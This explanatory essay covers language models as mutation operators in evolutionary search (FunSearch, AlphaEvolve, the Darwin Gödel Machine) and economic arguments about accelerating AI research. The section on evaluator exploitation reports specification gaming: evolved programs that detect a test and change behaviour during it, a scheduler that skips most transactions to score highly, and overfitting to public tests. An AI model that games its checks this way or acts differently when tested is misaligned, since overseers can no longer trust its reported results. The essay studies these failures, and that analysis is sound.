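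Silver and Sutton proposed extending this kind of learning to the whole world in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that high-quality human data was running out and that imitation could not take AI far beyond human knowledge. Future agents would learn from long streams of their own experience, act through computers and machines, and earn rewards based on measurements such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and used a proof checker to generate 100 million more.

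AlphaProof shows how much a system can improve through feedback after a human start, but software can check every step of its proofs. Software can also check results in Go, in Absolute Zero's puzzles, and in AlphaEvolve, where language models propose changes to computer programs. A health agent would have to wait months or years to find out whether its advice prevented disease. It could use heart rate as an earlier signal, but then it might learn to improve heart rate without improving health.

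## Language models as the source of variation in evolutionary search, 2023 to 2026

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by changing its parameters. Researchers have also built systems in which an unchanged language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program and other software tests each version. This is evolutionary search with a language model in place of random mutation.

### How the loop works

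Most of these systems follow the same steps:

1. Store a starting program, which can be very poor, together with its score.
2. Choose a parent from the stored programs, usually favouring high scores.
3. Give the language model the parent, often with a few other good programs, and ask for a better version.
4. Run the new program and score the result.
5. Store the program if it works, and return to step 2.

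Holland's genetic algorithm had a similar structure, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process as "a loop that mimics natural selection". The main difference is in step 3. A random change to a program usually breaks it or has no effect, which is one reason Friedberg's learner did worse than chance. Useful changes often involve several lines that must fit together. If a change needs five new lines, and random editing has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right, all five will be right about once in 10 billion tries. A language model has learned from human code which lines belong together, so it can propose all five at once. Many of its proposals still fail, but enough of them run for the scores to separate good changes from bad ones.

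In Evolution through Large Models, Joel Lehman and others used a model trained on code to mutate programs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites this work as an early example of using language models in evolutionary search.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch that December as the first use of a language model to make discoveries on open mathematical problems. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set. In two dimensions it has 4 points, but its size is unknown in eight dimensions, where the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points.

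FunSearch searched for a program that builds the set, rather than for the set itself. As Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, people wrote a skeleton program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, and the score was the size of the resulting set. If every point has the same priority, as at the start of the search, the skeleton produces a set of 2⁸ = 256 points. FunSearch found a function that produces a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

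Each prompt contained two earlier functions, numbered in order of score, and the first line of a third for the model to complete. The system kept its programs in separate groups called islands so that one early success could not take over them all. From time to time it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. The results took about a million samples from the model, whose parameters never changed. Even so, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

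The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of which parts of the system mattered. The task was to find a complete set of 3,003 vectors with certain properties. Mathematicians can use such a set to build large cap sets.

| Version of the system | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
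| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| Every program written from the original prompt, without evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No human-written skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank the smaller changes, but the average set sizes also showed that evolution and the skeleton were especially important. The last row is the most relevant to blind variation. The researchers designed the random mutations by hand and tried to make them able to reproduce FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, every run had stopped improving and was still at least 240 vectors short of the complete set, which FunSearch found after about 2 million programs. The random version still did better than the researchers expected, which they credited to the skeleton and the selection process.

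People also guided the search between runs. They noticed that a successful program treated the coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the next search to symmetric sets. This smaller search space let FunSearch solve larger versions of the problem.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single function. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), can change whole codebases and has reported results in both mathematics and engineering. It uses a fast Gemini model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate fewer but better ones.

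AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to do it with 7. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because a large matrix can be divided into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided again in the same way. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns allows six such divisions, so the new method needs about 88% as many multiplications as Strassen's, or (48 ÷ 49)⁶. For matrices with N rows and columns, the number of steps grows as N^2.792, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), compared with about N^2.807 for Strassen's method.

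The loop found the method with 48 multiplications by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than by changing the multiplications one at a time. The improvements to that program took 15 mutations. The result therefore combines evolutionary search, gradients and a pretrained model.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. AlphaEvolve also made one important operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the time spent on an operation, so this one had taken up only about 5% of training time.

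AlphaEvolve helped to train the models it runs on, but a single saving of 1% doesn't amount to rapid self-improvement. It had a larger effect on engineers' time. Google DeepMind says this kind of optimisation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. Engineers also built one of the system's circuit designs into the company's next AI chip.

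Such comparisons can leave out the work of setting up a search. Google DeepMind says preparing most of the mathematical experiments took only hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first scoring rule is often quick to write, but finding out what it fails to measure takes repeated attempts.

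### The Darwin Gödel Machine

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs that solve an outside problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also improves the program that makes the improvements. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests the changes instead.

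It evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read, edit and run code. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent examines records of its own performance and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The agent edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

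After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The changes also helped with another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

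Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the system. In one, the first agent wrote every modification, so better agents could not use their new abilities to improve their successors. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other kept no archive and always continued from the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score. Avida's programs had likewise reached their hardest function through a harmful mutation.

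The experiment shows that a loop can improve part of itself. But the language model's parameters and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed, and the first agent was deliberately simple. The final agent roughly matched the best open, human-designed agent whose results others had reproduced, so much of the gain may have been catching up with known designs. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all the agents descended from it. This addresses a weakness in the original system, where a high score on programming tasks is only an indirect sign that an agent will produce good offspring.

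### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

These successes don't show that evolution was responsible, because a good language model might write the same programs if asked often enough. The dispute over pass@k raises the same issue.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve project. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first method asked the model the same question repeatedly and kept the best answer. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and used scores only to pick the final winner. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had just one run per problem, so the exact counts could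 easily change.

The way people posed the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times the first.

This seems to conflict with FunSearch, which never found its complete set without evolution. One likely reason is that Gideoni and colleagues used a much newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model's first attempts are already close to the best solution, building on them helps less.

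More elaborate selection rules also bring no reliable benefit. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search schemes on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million samples. No scheme was reliably the best across the combinations, and versions of OpenEvolve, a popular open system, generally did worse than simpler schemes. The results suggest that the right amount of exploration depends on the model and the problem, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Even the baseline selected by score, always modifying the best program so far, so the experiment provides little evidence about search without selection.

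In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks. They sorted the changes to programs into nine types, such as fixing a bug, restructuring the algorithm or adjusting a numerical setting. Adjusting settings was the most common type. Adding an outside software library, making the code more efficient and restructuring the algorithm were less common but the most likely to raise a score.

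Much of the later search was wasteful. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, allowing only 24 tests for each. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score from the whole 100-round run. On these problems, the language model had often found a good structure early, and a much simpler method could have made the remaining improvements.

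The best way to divide a fixed number of rounds among separate runs also varies. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 separate runs of 200 rounds for each combination. They calculated how well each system would have done with fewer runs or fewer rounds. On one scheduling task, with about a tenth of the total rounds, a system called EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. On a task about sending data between cloud providers, EvoX ranked last with one run but first with 40. Many published comparisons use one to three runs, which can easily put the wrong system first.

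### Agents that run their own search

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model choose which earlier programs to look at, instead of having a fixed rule choose them. Its coding agent can look up any earlier attempt in a database, write its own tools and run experiments before submitting a program for scoring. When the agent gets stuck or its session record grows too long, it writes down what it has learned and a new agent takes over.

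One test was to reduce the number of steps that a simulated processor needs for a calculation. All the systems used the same model, Claude Opus 5:

| Amount spent | Best of three systems with evolutionary selection | CORAL, an earlier agent-run search | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,225 steps | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| $50 | 1,153 | 1,214 | 976 |
| $100 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |

With $25, AgentDiscover did better than the other systems with $100. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human competitors. CORAL also gives an agent control of the search, but it did slightly worse than the best evolutionary system at every budget, so agent control was not enough by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to the fresh starts and the database.

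Some agents chose evolutionary rules. In three of the eight sessions that the researchers examined, the agent queried the database for the best program based on each idea, which is how MAP-Elites selects. AgentDiscover is therefore still a loop of variation, testing and memory, but the model now uses foresight to choose parents as well as to make changes. Four agents running in parallel on one task found good solutions sooner than a single agent, but at no lower cost.

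The best search strategy can also change during a run. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, Yu and Yang (2026) evolved the written guidance that their coding agents followed. When they reused the best guidance from the end of one search, unchanged, in a new search, it did worse than guidance that continued to evolve. They suggest that the fixed guidance suited the late stage of a search and lacked the strategies needed at the start. They ran each version only twice, so this is weak evidence.

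### Programs that exploit their evaluator

A better search also finds the mistakes in its evaluator faster. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many other researchers collected examples of such mistakes from their own work. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast movement grew tall and fell over, because falling counted as moving. A program meant to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. In Avida, a researcher tested each mutant separately in order to remove those that copied themselves faster. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves during it.

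Language models produce the same kind of result. Oved and colleagues used a standard task in which a program has to arrange 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The score was

1,000,000 ÷ (1 + total time).

The best program that handled every transaction took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another program took only 46 units and scored 21,277 because it scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The evaluator checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones.

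Only 2 of that system's 40 runs found this trick, so a single run would probably have missed it. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, ten runs have a 40% chance of finding it, and forty runs have an 87% chance. The search then keeps the exploit because it has the highest score, so extra trials can improve the reported result while making the actual result worse.

Other failures are harder to notice. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found flaws in several evaluators that earlier projects had used. After they corrected the evaluator for a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover's score fell from 0.926 to 0.795. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. One program's public score had risen while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

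Overfitting can happen even when the score measures the right thing. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve an algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. They scored each version by how much a perfect opponent could win against it in four games. The evolved algorithm did better than human-designed ones on most of 18 games, but it was very complicated. When the researchers kept only its three central ideas, its typical losses rose about sixfold on the four games used for scoring but fell by about a quarter on the other 14. Much of the added complexity had helped only on the four scoring games.

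Exploits can also spread in evolutionary search, because a program that cheats successfully becomes an example in later prompts. The same sharing of results lets a population build on its best work.

Users have to supply much of the knowledge that makes the evolutionary loop work. Google sells AlphaEvolve as an online service that includes the language models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that the design of the evaluator depends on what the customer wants to achieve.

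### Proof checkers as evaluators

In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A proof that passes therefore establishes the theorem, unless the checker itself has an error. By contrast, a scheduling program can earn a high score without producing a useful schedule.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of these and wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked every step. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions under the contest's rules and gave all four full marks.

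People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A checker also gives no partial credit for a nearly complete proof. A system can get partial feedback by dividing the proof into smaller results and checking each one separately, much as Arthur's lock becomes easy when each correct wheel stays in place. But a person or program has to choose useful intermediate results, and the checker doesn't show which ones will help.

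Most work on AI systems has no such evaluator. A system can raise its benchmark score without becoming more useful, so a benchmark score is closer to the scheduling score than to a formal proof.

### What feedback adds to a pretrained model

All of these loops depend on pretraining. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that repeating one of their searches with StarCoder, an open model, would take about 0.5% of the energy used to train that model by gradient descent on human text. In Campbell's view, the model's proposals also draw on the many trials that went into the human code it learned from.

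Still, feedback helped these systems find results that no one had published, such as a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions and a 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 complex matrices that also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Even repeated sampling needs an evaluator to pick out the one good program among many bad ones. These systems therefore show that feedback can take a pretrained model beyond what people already know, at least where software can score the results, but they don't show that feedback could have produced the knowledge the model started with.

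FunSearch's random mutations came closer to testing feedback without a pretrained model to propose changes, and they stopped improving well short of the goal. But that test was small compared with natural selection. It used 50 million programs, about a sixth of the number of bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks at the end of a day.

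## Why faster experiments may or may not mean faster progress

AlphaEvolve can finish in days work that used to take engineers weeks. AI systems won't necessarily improve several times faster as a result, because the gain also depends on how much each extra cycle adds. Factory engineers were the first to measure how gains depend on the number of cycles.

### Learning curves

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a rule that links improvement to repetition. The labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output to date doubled. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. As a formula,

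hours for plane n = hours for the first plane × n^(−0.32).

In the formula, efficiency depends only on the number of planes built, so a factory that builds twice as fast reaches the same efficiency in half the time. However, each further 20% improvement requires building as many planes as the factory has already built, so a factory with constant output improves more and more slowly.

The rule is hard to test because output and time usually grow together. If total output grows at a constant rate, costs also fall at a constant rate, and we can't tell from the records whether experience or the passage of time lowered them. Cheaper planes also sell better, so falling costs may cause output to rise as well as result from it. In AI, the number of researchers, the number of experiments and the amount of compute have also grown together.

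Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar rule for AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper's measure, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. Estimates of r are about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 5 for the chips that train AI systems. Wright's rule gives 0.32 on the same scale, though Wright counted planes rather than research effort.

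### The case for speed

Shorter cycles reduce the time lost to mistakes. If a researcher finds after a run that the data were faulty, a month-long run has wasted a month and a day-long run only a day. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers said that "bugs" can include experiments that run correctly but answer a misguided question. One thought that avoiding such errors would make research significantly more efficient.

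More cycles also test more ideas, which makes it more likely that at least one will work. Another interviewee suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others. If so, each additional test is another chance to find one of those few.

Gains also compound. Over a year, an improvement of 1% per cycle adds up to 13% with monthly cycles, 68% with weekly cycles and a factor of 38 with daily cycles. These figures hold only if every cycle yields 1%, including the 365th.

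The history of machine learning offers some support for the idea that faster experiments mean faster progress. Around 2009, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 AlexNet, a network that took five to six days to train on two GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. A later standard image network took 29 hours to train on 8 GPUs. Researchers cut that to one hour with 256 GPUs in 2017, and to under seven minutes with 2,048 in 2018.

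GPUs made both faster training and larger networks possible, so this history does not separate the effect of speed from the effect of size. Developers of the leading models used much of the extra speed to train larger models, and Forethought notes that the main training phase of the most powerful systems can still take several months. Cycles became much shorter mainly for models of a fixed size, such as the small language model used in the NanoGPT speed contests.

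### Steps that do not get faster

In 1967 the American computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If that part takes a share w of the original time, and everything else becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k).

Suppose a research team spends 60% of each cycle waiting for compute, and AI tools make the remaining work ten times faster. The cycle then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former length, so it runs only 1.56 times faster. The team now spends 94% of each cycle waiting, so better AI tools can add little more. Even if the other work took no time, the cycle would run only 1.67 times faster than it did originally.

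Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast. Most of them said the main remaining constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

The researchers expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. If an experiment needs four hours of coding and one hour of computing, coding ten times faster makes the whole experiment 3.6 times faster. If it needs four hours of coding and 100 hours of computing, the same coding speedup saves less than 4% of the total time.

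Abundant AI labour could also shorten the wait for results. It could monitor every run constantly, stop unpromising ones early, and design smaller experiments to answer the same question. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can choose.

Training each new generation of models is another slow step. Forethought suggests dividing efficiency gains between speed and size. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can make its runs three times shorter and still give each run the equivalent of ten times more compute. Each generation would improve less than if the company had used the whole gain for size, but the next one would start sooner.

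### Serial and parallel work

A team can also save time by doing more things at once, but the savings run out. Gradient descent shows this with unusual precision. At each step, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and more chips can process a larger batch in the same time. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate, so training needs fewer steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how many fewer. With a single parameter, the derivation goes as follows:

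1. Let g be the true gradient and v the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to v ÷ B.
2. A step of size ε changes the loss by −εg² + ½ε²h(g² + v ÷ B) on average, where h is the curvature of the loss. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases.
3. The best choice of ε lowers the loss by (g² ÷ 2h) ÷ (1 + b ÷ B), where b = v ÷ g² measures the noise relative to the gradient.
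4. If a run without noise would take S_min steps, a run with batches of B therefore takes S = S_min × (1 + b ÷ B).
5. The number of examples is E = B × S = S_min × (B + b). Very small batches bring this down to its minimum, E_min = S_min × b, so E = E_min × (1 + B ÷ b).
6. Because b ÷ B and B ÷ b multiply to 1,

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1.

Steps determine how long the run takes, and examples determine how much compute it uses. If b is 1,000 and S_min is 10,000, the trade-off looks like this:

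| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 makes the run 5.5 times shorter and less than doubles the compute. Increasing it further to 100,000 makes the run only about half as long and takes 50 times as much compute. Larger batches start to save much less time for the extra compute around the critical batch size, which is close to b.

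McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from about 20 images, for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for a program that plays the team version of the video game Dota 2. The critical size typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because the gradient shrinks as a model improves while the noise stays about the same. The derivation covers only a single step of ideal size, but the curve fitted most of the runs closely.

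No equally well-measured curve exists for research as a whole, so economists use a rule of thumb for how much parallel workers duplicate each other's efforts. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that research speed grows with the square root of labour, and that multiplying the number of parallel workers by n multiplies effective labour by only n^0.6. Under these assumptions, 30 times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times faster, while the same researchers thinking 30 times faster make it 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times faster. Both changes multiply the hours of thought by 30, but faster thinking speeds up progress about twice as much because each idea can build on the one before. The exponents are informed guesses, so the ratio is only an illustration.

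### Scarce compute

With a square-root rule, progress can become as fast as anyone likes if enough labour is available. Critics of this assumption say that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need compute. The two sides usually state their disagreement with a formula from economics called the constant-elasticity model:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ).

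Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is labour, a is the weight given to compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by 2%.

When ρ is negative, compute limits the pace, even as L grows without limit. If K is 1 and both weights are ½, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches (½)^(1 ÷ ρ), or 2^(−1 ÷ ρ). The maximum is therefore 2⁵ = 32 times the original pace for ρ = −0.2, but only twice the original pace for ρ = −1.

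| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. An early speed-up from AI tools is therefore weak evidence about which row is right, even though the rows differ enormously later.

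The table matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that if AI research resembles American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, such an explosion would soon fizzle out. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two. The Epoch argument applies them to changes of a factor of a million. The estimates also describe adding workers, not making them cleverer or faster. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

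This last step assumes part of what is in dispute, since sceptics believe that such researchers would soon run out of compute. The point about extrapolation is stronger, but it weakens confident forecasts of an explosion as well as confident denials. A commenter on Davidson's post added that the formula is symmetrical, so researchers with only an abacus could have used it to conclude that even modern chips would make them just a few times faster.

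Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional labour adds nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

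The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and because the companies do not publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is one of the quantities they wanted to study.

Researchers' own guesses suggest that progress depends less on compute than the formula with equal weights implies. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, in which AI researchers expected to make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In the formula, the same cut would slow progress by 68% at ρ = 0 and by 76% at ρ = −0.4. But researchers who imagine having less compute may underestimate how much depends on it, and the effect of a small reduction is weak evidence of what would happen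 if labour grew a thousandfold.

Companies can also increase their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The fixed-compute scenario is useful for working out what faster research could achieve by itself.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with enough compute, later improvements may take more work than earlier ones. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of their study, each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

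*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of large gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat. Developers removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it.

Faster research can overcome the growing difficulty of making progress if the extra research effort outpaces it. Forethought gives the example of an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After the first two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two such researchers.

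| Papers needed for each doubling | Time each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 months | progress slows |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 months | progress stays exponential |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 months | progress accelerates |

In the last row, the times add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so the model predicts infinite progress in that time. Physical limits would prevent this, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The dividing line is r = 1, where doubling the total research effort exactly doubles software efficiency.

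Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would accelerate if r were above 1. They start with 1.4, from image recognition, and raise it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and other techniques add to the gains. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly because compute would no longer be growing and the easiest improvements would be gone. Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate can't show whether progress would accelerate.

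In Tadepalli's model, AI systems can become more efficient, which lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable, which lets them do a larger share of the research. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the existing compute has to cover more and more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns from both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return from capability at 3.45 and from efficiency at 1.07. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, progress accelerates 49% of the time.

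Nearly half of the uncertainty about this result comes from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute that experiments and training need, so a compute shortage could stop an acceleration that the model predicts.

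### Whether small experiments predict large ones

A company with little compute for each idea can test many ideas at a small scale and apply the best to its large models. This works only if small experiments predict what happens in large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But one of Forethought's interviewees warned that some methods help only at a large scale. Training on human ratings of a model's answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so someone who tested it only on the two earlier models could have rejected it.

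*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such differences are. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues added well-known improvements to small models or removed them, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

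They then repeated the comparison at several sizes. Most changes to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped about equally at every size, so a small test gave the right answer. The switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM, was different. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the total gain is about 3,360-fold:

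| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at all sizes | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as compute grows. Researchers who rely on small experiments may therefore rank ordinary improvements correctly but misjudge the rare changes that matter most. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With a million times more compute, it is 32 times as efficient as the old design, but anyone who relied on the small test would have discarded it.

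Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from different improvements overlap. Multiplying the gains from separate tests predicted that a model with all the changes would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. A lab that quickly tests many changes one at a time can easily overestimate the gain from combining them.

The largest Transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the conclusion about large models depends on extending the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues note that a small error in the LSTM's trend could change the exact figures. Their experiments also didn't test improvements in training data, which may be a large part of the progress since then.

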